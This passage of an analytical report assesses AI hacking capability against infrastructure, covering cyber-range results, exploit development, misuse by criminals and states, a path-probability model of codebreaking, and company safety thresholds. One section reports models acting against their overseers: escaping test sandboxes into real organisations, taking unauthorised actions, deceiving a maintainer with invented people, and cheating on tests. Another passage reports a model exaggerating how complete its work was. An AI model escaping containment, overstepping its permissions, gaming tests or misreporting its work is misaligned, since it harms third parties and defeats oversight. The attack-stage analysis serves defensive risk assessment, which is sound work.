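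Other ranges give similar results. The security company Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, in which a model must complete a whole attack to score. Epoch AI lists success rates of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview, outside testers saw the model complete a private range built around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. But the model found no new way to attack a properly configured test environment with up-to-date software.

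There is some evidence that models directed by people can find weaknesses in the defended systems of careful organisations. AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of their own cloud platform. They found several, including one that was previously unknown and would have let an attacker impersonate other users. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports a US official's statement that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified systems during an authorised test. These results don't show that a model could get in from outside, exploit the weaknesses and avoid detection.

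### A simulated industrial plant

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, covers operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In May 2026, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The earlier version had failed in April, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first. Requiring that route is realistic, because attackers usually reach a plant's controllers through other machines, but it means the April failure provides almost no evidence about the model's ability to attack the industrial equipment itself.

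The later success is important because it shows that a general AI model can get through both the office computers and the controllers in one attack without help. But the model made only ten attempts and succeeded in three, so its true success rate on this range could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and its rate on a different plant could be well outside that.

Few other tests cover industrial equipment. OwnYourAI's *CritBench* summarises the argument that existing tests overwhelmingly use office-style computing and miss the specialised languages that industrial devices use. The CritBench test puts AI agents in simulated electrical substations. NLR's *Cybersecurity artificial intelligence* describes work at a US national laboratory on how attackers might use models to discover devices and adapt to changing conditions in energy systems. The Department of Energy says that standard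 tests change only the model and keep everything else fixed, so they can fail to predict how a system will perform in a changing environment.

Unfamiliar equipment is an obstacle because a model can't learn from public text how a particular water utility has set up its pump controllers. Human attackers face the same problem and often solve it by reading the engineers' documents on the office network. A model reads documents much faster than a person, so the obstacle may be smaller than it looks. Nobody has published a test that would settle the question.

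Simulations also can't show how much physical damage an attack would do. A simulated attack succeeds when the software reaches a state its designers chose as the goal. In a real plant, a mechanical safety valve might open, or an operator might hear a strange noise and switch to manual control. An attacker who stopped a pump for ten minutes and one who destroyed it might look the same in a range that only checks whether the right command arrived.

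### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Intruders often get in through software flaws, so progress in exploiting them affects what models can do to real networks. In its June 2026 review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single score for each model and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

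Much of the jump came from tests of exploit development, including one built from 405 smart contracts, which are programs on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum that hold and pay out money automatically. Thieves had robbed all 405 between 2020 and 2025. In a simulation, Mythos Preview exploited every one that Anthropic tested. It used mistakes in the programs, so it didn't need to break the signatures that protect Ethereum accounts.

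Some confusion about Mythos Preview arose because testers had two versions of it. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Several older tests had also become too easy to reveal differences between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disagrees that there was a jump, writing that the newest models' performance is in line with long-term trends. It cites a test of general programming as an example. In early 2025, researchers predicted that scores on this test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year or so, and they were largely right. But models could have improved at programming as predicted while improving faster at developing exploits. In its technical report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic suggests that overall ability jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and has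 since improved at roughly the old pace.

AISI measures progress in AI hacking by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI can't say by how much because its test set has few long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

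The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded publicly. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that make important software. But Anthropic also gave those companies up to $100 million of free use, so they searched much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

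Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is one of the few programs that developers had already searched thoroughly for flaws with older AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case even a far better model would have found almost nothing.

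Epoch AI thinks the clearest practical gain is telling real flaws from false alarms. A model that can write an exploit can test whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from having to investigate each report. The security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models, including Mythos Preview, did the equivalent of a year of test attacks on its products in under three weeks. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

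The models have improved since that review. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November version is better at finding flaws. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to everyone as Fable, with safeguards against misuse, and lets organisations apply for the version with fewer restrictions.

Better exploit development matters most in the weeks after a software maker releases a fix. Attackers can use the fix to find the flaw, and Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws known to be exploited. If a model can turn a published fix into a working exploit within hours, most of those organisations are exposed for almost all the time they take to patch.

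### Models that entered real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI companies and AISI discovered that models had gone beyond their practice networks and targeted real people and organisations without being asked to. The incidents are unusual evidence because no test designer had planted the weaknesses or made sure that an attack route existed.

The AISI incident took place between July 25 and July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving them connected to the internet and switching off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6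 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought several attempts had nearly succeeded and that only human vigilance had stopped them.

Mythos 5 researched real people and tried to deceive them, which are parts of an intrusion that the ranges leave out. It wasn't very stealthy. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised activity had started about three days earlier, and an organisation with weaker monitoring might have taken much longer to notice.

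OpenAI's models got further. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* summarises OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is probably the strongest public evidence of a real intrusion by AI models acting without human direction, because they had to find and use a new flaw, then continue into another organisation's network.

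The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it eventually found four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had given it access. In each case Claude got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, a model that never finished The Last Ones. Getting into some real system is evidently easier than taking over the entire simulated system in The Last Ones.

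Anthropic's widest search, of about 481 million records of model activity, found no other incident as serious. This is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed if it tried, because most of those records came from other kinds of work or from environments with no internet connection.

Models also act without authorisation during tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one AISI study tried shortcuts or prohibited actions during hacking tasks. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Kovacs reports that Mythos 5.2, by contrast, was less likely to break out of its test environment in controlled tests.

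How often a model attacks without permission depends on its inclinations as well as its ability, so a better-behaved model isn't necessarily less capable. A criminal with an unrestricted model would tell it to attack. Cheating also makes test scores harder to interpret. A model that reaches the goal by a forbidden shortcut hasn't shown the skill the test was supposed to measure, but the shortcut might still be useful to a real attacker, who has no rules to follow.

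### Criminals and governments

People have also used AI models deliberately in real attacks. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon saw no sign that the attackers had exploited flaws in the firewalls. The devices accepted logins from the internet with weak passwords and no one-time codes. AI helped the attackers plan and write their tools. When they met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one.

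In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group broke into a few of its targets, mostly with existing hacking tools. Claude's results sometimes included login details that didn't work or public information presented as secret, so the attackers had to check them.

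Three months before that, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some over $500,000. These cases changed how experts write about the subject. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a regular review by a large group of experts, discussed AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms. The 2026 edition discusses real attacks, including semi-autonomous ones by state-level actors.

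Most of what the public knows about the two Claude cases comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little about the 2025 espionage campaign for others to check its account. Anthropic could see the campaign only because the attackers used its servers, and would have missed it if they had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

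That is becoming a realistic choice. AISI found in July 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but usually did it when asked again. The campaigns that Anthropic and Amazon described used models older than Mythos Preview, so attackers may soon be able to download models at least as good as the ones those groups used.

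### Many shallow intrusions or one deep attack

How useful a model is to an attacker depends partly on whether the attacker has a specific target. The criminals in the 600-firewall case didn't mind which organisations they got into, but an attacker who wants to stop the pumps at one water utility has to get into that utility.

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of getting control of any given small company's network, and each attempt costs $85. An attacker could try 1,000 companies for $85,000 and expect to succeed at about 30 of them, at less than $3,000 each. The same model would fail 97% of the time against one chosen utility. The attacker could try again, but each failure might alert the staff, and whatever stopped the first attempt would probably stop the second. (The 3% is invented. No published test gives the rate for real companies.)

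Current models therefore look better suited to many shallow intrusions than to a single deep attack. Low cost and speed help most when attackers can abandon difficult targets, as they did in the documented campaigns. The Last Ones requires a deeper attack than those campaigns did, since the model has to take over the entire network, but its designers guaranteed that there was a way to do it.

Shallow attacks can still have physical effects. Small water and power companies are often poorly protected, and an attacker who doesn't mind which one fails can search for controllers that still have their factory passwords. The attackers in Poland disabled equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms by exploiting a few common weaknesses, and a model could speed up repeating the same attack at many sites. The electricity kept flowing, though, and a long blackout would probably also require preventing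 operators from restoring power quickly.

Many small disruptions could still add up. If 50 water utilities lost their office computers in the same week, recovery specialists might not be able to reach them all. No test measures this, because each range contains only one network.

### Long operations with little feedback

A deep attack on infrastructure can take months, but the longest published tests would take a human expert less than three working days. The intruders who used the hidden program BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for more than a year on average. An attacker who stays that long spends much of the time waiting, watching and deciding what not to touch.

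Errors also accumulate as attacks get longer. A model that finishes 60% of 32-step attacks would finish only about 20% of 100-step attacks if its reliability per step stayed the same. Real operations differ somewhat because an attacker can often retry a failed step, but in a monitored network some mistakes can't be undone because they reveal the intruder.

Cyber ranges give a model quick feedback, such as whether a password works. An intruder in a power company may wait weeks to learn whether a change went unnoticed, or never find out. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 includes an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found the model especially strong where "objective feedback is abundant" and weaker on open-ended work that requires judgement. Anthropic's own staff saw it state guesses as facts, exaggerate how complete its work was, and repeat actions that weren't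 working. These observations come from research and engineering rather than hacking, but the same habits would be a problem for an intruder who needs to stay hidden.

The tests may also underestimate what models can do. AISI found that performance on its range was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, and that newer models gained the most from larger token budgets. A government could use far more tokens on an important target. It could also have experienced hackers make the few decisions that need judgement and leave the rest to the model, as the group that used Claude in 2025 did. If a model fails when working alone, a utility still doesn't know how it would fare against a skilled team using that model.

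### The part codebreaking played

None of these published accounts describes a model succeeding by breaking a cryptographic scheme mathematically. The weaknesses in the outside testers' private range were outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords; the 600 firewalls had weak passwords; and OpenAI's models escaped through a software flaw.

AISI's shorter tests are separate tasks covering several skills, including cryptography, attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. AISI reports the scores by difficulty, not by skill, so outsiders can't tell how much the cryptography tasks contributed. The cryptography tasks are also contest-style puzzles, not research cryptanalysis. The ranges may contain badly stored keys or passwords, but using those isn't codebreaking.

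The order of events also suggests that codebreaking wasn't necessary for these attacks. AISI published Mythos Preview's first complete attack on The Last Ones before Anthropic reported any new mathematics from the model. The early version of Opus 4.6 had entered a real organisation's systems in January.

However, these tests gave models little chance to benefit from codebreaking. Designers build a range around weaknesses that people already know how to exploit. Even a model that could compute any elliptic-curve private key would have little need to do so in a network full of reused passwords.

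## How should a codebreaking result change an estimate of what AI could do to infrastructure?

Without a test of how much a model would gain from codebreaking, an analyst can still make a rough estimate by splitting an attack into stages. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises AI companies to write out the stages of a possible attack and look for the bottlenecks where a model would help most.

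### Paths and stages

Attackers can usually reach a goal by several paths. Each stage of a path has a probability of success, assuming the attacker has completed the earlier stages. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of completing the whole path.

Suppose an AI model working alone tries to stop the pumps at a town's water utility. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate the method. The model has a 0.6 chance of getting in with stolen login details, a 0.5 chance of then reaching the pump controllers, and a 0.2 chance of then causing a physical effect. Its chance of completing this path is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06.

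On another path, the model intercepts an engineer's remote connection and impersonates the utility's server. It has a 0.1 chance of getting between the engineer and the server on the network. It must then break the scheme that proves the server's identity, which it currently can't do, so this stage has a probability of 0. The last two stages are the same as before, so the path's overall probability is 0.1 × 0 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.

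| Situation | Stolen-login path | Codebreaking path | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| The break becomes certain | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| No break, but twice the chance of a physical effect | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Both changes | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Raising the chance of a cryptographic break from zero to one adds only 0.01 to the estimate, because the model must still complete the other stages of the path that uses the break. Doubling the model's skill with pumps adds 0.06, because every path ends with the pump stage.

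The result depends heavily on who is attacking. A government that controls the engineer's internet provider might have a 0.9 chance of getting into position, and if it could break the encryption, its chance of succeeding that way would be 0.09.

The answer also depends on how the target is built. In 2023 researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue disclosed a weakness in TETRA, a radio system used by police forces, and by some utilities and railways to send commands to remote equipment. One of its encryption algorithms had an 80-bit key, but an undisclosed step reduced it to 32 bits, so a laptop could try every possible key in about a minute. Someone who broke the encryption on such a link could send commands by radio without first moving through the office network. If an attacker has a 0.5 chance of getting within range, is certain to break the encryption, and has the same 0.2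 chance of causing an effect, the overall chance of success is 0.1, which is higher than for the stolen-login path.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from how many actors would try a type of attack, how often they would launch it, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm a success would cause. A codebreaking program could change the other factors as well as the chance of success. For example, if it needs only one command to run, more people might try to use it.

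### Shared stages and repeated attempts

Adding 0.06 and 0.01 ignores the fact that both paths lead through the same network to the same pumps. If the model can't work out the pump settings, it fails on both. A better method is to combine the two ways in before multiplying by the later stages. The chance that at least one way in works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64, so the overall chance of success is 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.064. On this calculation, the break adds 0.004 instead of 0.01.

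Repeated attempts can make the break matter even less. If the model could try ten separate sets of stolen login details, each with a 0.6 chance of working, it would almost certainly get in. Its overall chance of success would rise to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the break would add almost nothing as a second way in. A failed login may alert the staff, though, so later attempts would probably be less likely to work than the first.

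If the model attacks ten utilities and has an independent 0.06 chance at each, it has a 46% chance of stopping the pumps at one or more. This assumes that the 0.2 for a physical effect means one plant in five is easy enough for the model. It could instead mean there is a one-in-five chance that the model understands pump controllers at all. In that case, failure at one plant makes failure at the others more likely, and the chance of at least one success is only about 19%.

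### One forged update, many utilities

The estimate changes most when a single break reaches many targets. Suppose 100 utilities use the same pump controller, which installs any update that carries the manufacturer's signature. The model has a 0.1 chance of taking over the manufacturer's update server and a 0.2 chance of writing an update that stops the pumps. If it can also forge the signature, its chance of stopping the pumps at all 100 utilities is 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

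A 2% chance of success is a third of the chance on the stolen-login path, but a success affects all 100 utilities, for an average of two per attempt. The stolen-login path averages 0.06 utilities per attempt, so the model would need about 33 attempts on that path to do as much damage on average. The average of two understates the danger because a successful attempt disables every utility's pumps at once, when there may not be enough repair crews for all of them.

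But attackers can sometimes get a valid signature without a break. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence altered an update to SolarWinds' network-management program before the company signed it and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers. If the model had a 0.3 chance of getting a valid signature without a break, it would already average 0.6 utilities per attempt, and a break would raise that average to two. A break adds nothing where owners have left signature checks switched off, as at the Polish wind and solar farms.

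### A general AI model with a codebreaking program

A general AI model might take over an update server but be unable to sign its update. A program that recovers private keys can't take over the server, but it could supply the key the model needs to complete the attack. The model would find the manufacturer's public key, pass it to the program, convert the output into a usable private key, and sign the update. These steps take only ordinary programming, and Claude has already done something harder by adapting factoring software to run on graphics chips.

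A test of the model's own codebreaking ability would miss part of the danger, because the model could run a program someone else wrote.

A human team could use the same program. Suppose a skilled team has a 0.8 chance of getting in with stolen login details, 0.5 of getting into position to intercept a connection, 0.7 of reaching the controllers and 0.5 of causing a physical effect. For the forged update, the team has a 0.3 chance of taking over the server and 0.5 of writing a working update. The table assumes that nobody can get a valid signature without the program.

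| Attacker | Chance of stopping the pumps at one chosen utility | Average number of utilities hit by a forged update |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled person with the program | 0% | 0 |
| AI model alone | 6% | 0 |
| AI model with the program | 6.4% | 2 |
| Human team alone | 28% | 0 |
| Human team with the program | 31.5% | 15 |

The program helps the human team most, because the team is better at everything else. A government that already employs such a team, like the one behind Flame, would gain little from adding this AI model. An unskilled criminal with a stolen copy of the program would gain a great deal from the model, which would supply all the missing stages.

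AI models can also make more attempts than the team because they can be copied. If the team could attack five utilities a year, it would succeed against about 1.6 on average. A hundred copies of the model, each attacking one utility, would succeed against about 6.4. But the copies would have the same gaps in their knowledge, so they might all fail for the same reason.

### Cyber thresholds in company safety policies

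The leading AI companies have policies on when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Google mentions cryptanalysis in its definition of dangerous hacking ability, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

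A practical break could arguably count under these definitions. A model that found a way to forge signatures on updates to widely used software, and did so, would seem to meet the High standard. The HAWK attack would not, because no real system relied on HAWK. The Critical definition is harder to apply because it seems to have been written for software flaws, which differ from program to program, whereas one broken signature scheme could expose thousands of programs. The definition refers to a "tool-augmented model", so OpenAI would presumably have to assess a model together with any codebreaking program it could use.

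OpenAI has applied the Critical level once. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached it. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of browser exploitation. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones, and Astra found and used two more that were previously unknown. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI cites no cryptanalysis, so Astra apparently would have reached Critical even if it had never broken a cipher.

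The definitions may soon change. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its cyber threshold more broadly. A model reaches the threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google sets its thresholds by identifying the main paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Cryptanalysis would count if it were one of those abilities. Google also tests models with added software to approximate the systems other people are likely to build with them.

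Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for models at this threshold, partly because automated defence and "social adaptation" could limit the damage if someone stole one. This reasoning is reasonable for software flaws, which an AI model can help to patch, but less convincing for a mathematical break, because cryptographic schemes take a long time to replace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. The research threshold applies to fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, and cryptanalysis might well be one of them. But the examples Anthropic gives are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, and Anthropic currently tests only for AI research.

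Anthropic treats hacking as dangerous. It restricted access to Mythos Preview and runs filters that block exploit development. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that hacking has no chapter or rating in the company's risk report, yet accounts for more of the report's changes than any other topic. But without a threshold, outsiders can't tell in advance how much hacking or codebreaking ability would lead Anthropic to add safeguards.

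### What to ask about a codebreaking claim

Five questions are enough to place most codebreaking claims in the path model. The table applies them to three results from 2026.

| Question | Factoring of RSA-896 | Attack on HAWK-256 | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scheme? | RSA, with a key much shorter than websites use | The smallest version of a candidate signature scheme | Not disclosed; reportedly a form of elliptic-curve cryptography |
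| How practical is the attack? | Ran to completion in ten days | Runs to completion in under four hours | Not disclosed |
| What kind of system found it? | People devised the method decades ago; a general AI model adapted the software | A general AI model | Unreleased general AI models |
| How much did people help? | Stephen Weis ran the project | One researcher gave occasional guidance | Not disclosed |
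| What access does the attack need? | Only the public number | Only the public key | Not disclosed |

A utility mainly needs to know which scheme was broken, how practical the attack is, and what access it requires. If the utility doesn't use the scheme, its break stage stays at 0. If the attack costs $1 million per key, the break stage is 0 for most criminals but perhaps not for governments. If the attacker must be on the network path, the chance of getting there limits how much the break can raise the estimate.

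Depending on the scheme, a break can even be good for infrastructure. Wetmore (2026) calls the discovery encouraging in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust. If the flaw had stayed hidden for another decade, manufacturers might have built HAWK into pump controllers that are hard to update.

When estimating what an AI model could do, it matters more what kind of system found the attack and how much people helped. Weis's result shows why it helps to consider each part of the work separately. Factoring the number shows what the sieve can do with enough chips, while adapting the software shows that Claude can do difficult programming, which is also useful in hacking. Human help includes choosing the problem and rejecting bad ideas, so "the AI found it" could describe anything from a single instruction to months of close collaboration.

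Too little is known about the December weaknesses for a utility to quantify the break precisely, but it can still prepare by listing where it uses elliptic curves and RSA.

### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat a codebreaking tool as if it were a hacker. Someone who hears that a program has factored a record-breaking number might double their estimate of the chance of a physical effect from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the program contains nothing about pumps. That would raise the estimate for the stolen-login path from 0.06 to 0.12.

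This mistake could also lead a utility to buy the wrong defense first. If one-time codes cut the chance of getting in with stolen login details from 0.6 to 0.1, the probability of the stolen-login path falls from 0.06 to 0.01. Replacing the cryptography on the engineer's connection lowers the risk by at most 0.01, even if an attacker can definitely break the existing cryptography. One-time codes would therefore be the better first purchase, though the utility should still replace vulnerable signatures on its controllers because an attacker could exploit them to forge updates.

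If a general AI model's hacking skill is unknown, a cryptographic break can be evidence that it is better at the other stages too, as in the earlier likelihood-ratio example. It would therefore also be a mistake to dismiss the break as only mathematics. Anthropic points out that the HAWK and AES attacks don't affect any systems in use, but that doesn't mean the model behind them is harmless.

Suppose a model like that breaks a scheme nobody uses, and an analyst therefore raises the model's chance of moving through the network from 0.5 to 0.6 and its chance of causing a physical effect from 0.2 to 0.3. Its chance of succeeding through the stolen-login path then rises from 0.06 to 0.108, even though the break itself is useless to an attacker. A practical break from a specialised tool raised the same model's chance only to 0.064.

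Underestimating a model has already had consequences. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires this monitoring when it trains its most capable models, though it takes roughly 20% more computing.

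If an untested model unexpectedly breaks a cipher, its developer can measure the model's hacking ability directly and fairly cheaply. With Opus 4.6, an attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost $85. Even at ten times that price, a hundred attempts would cost $85,000, which is less than the HAWK research cost.
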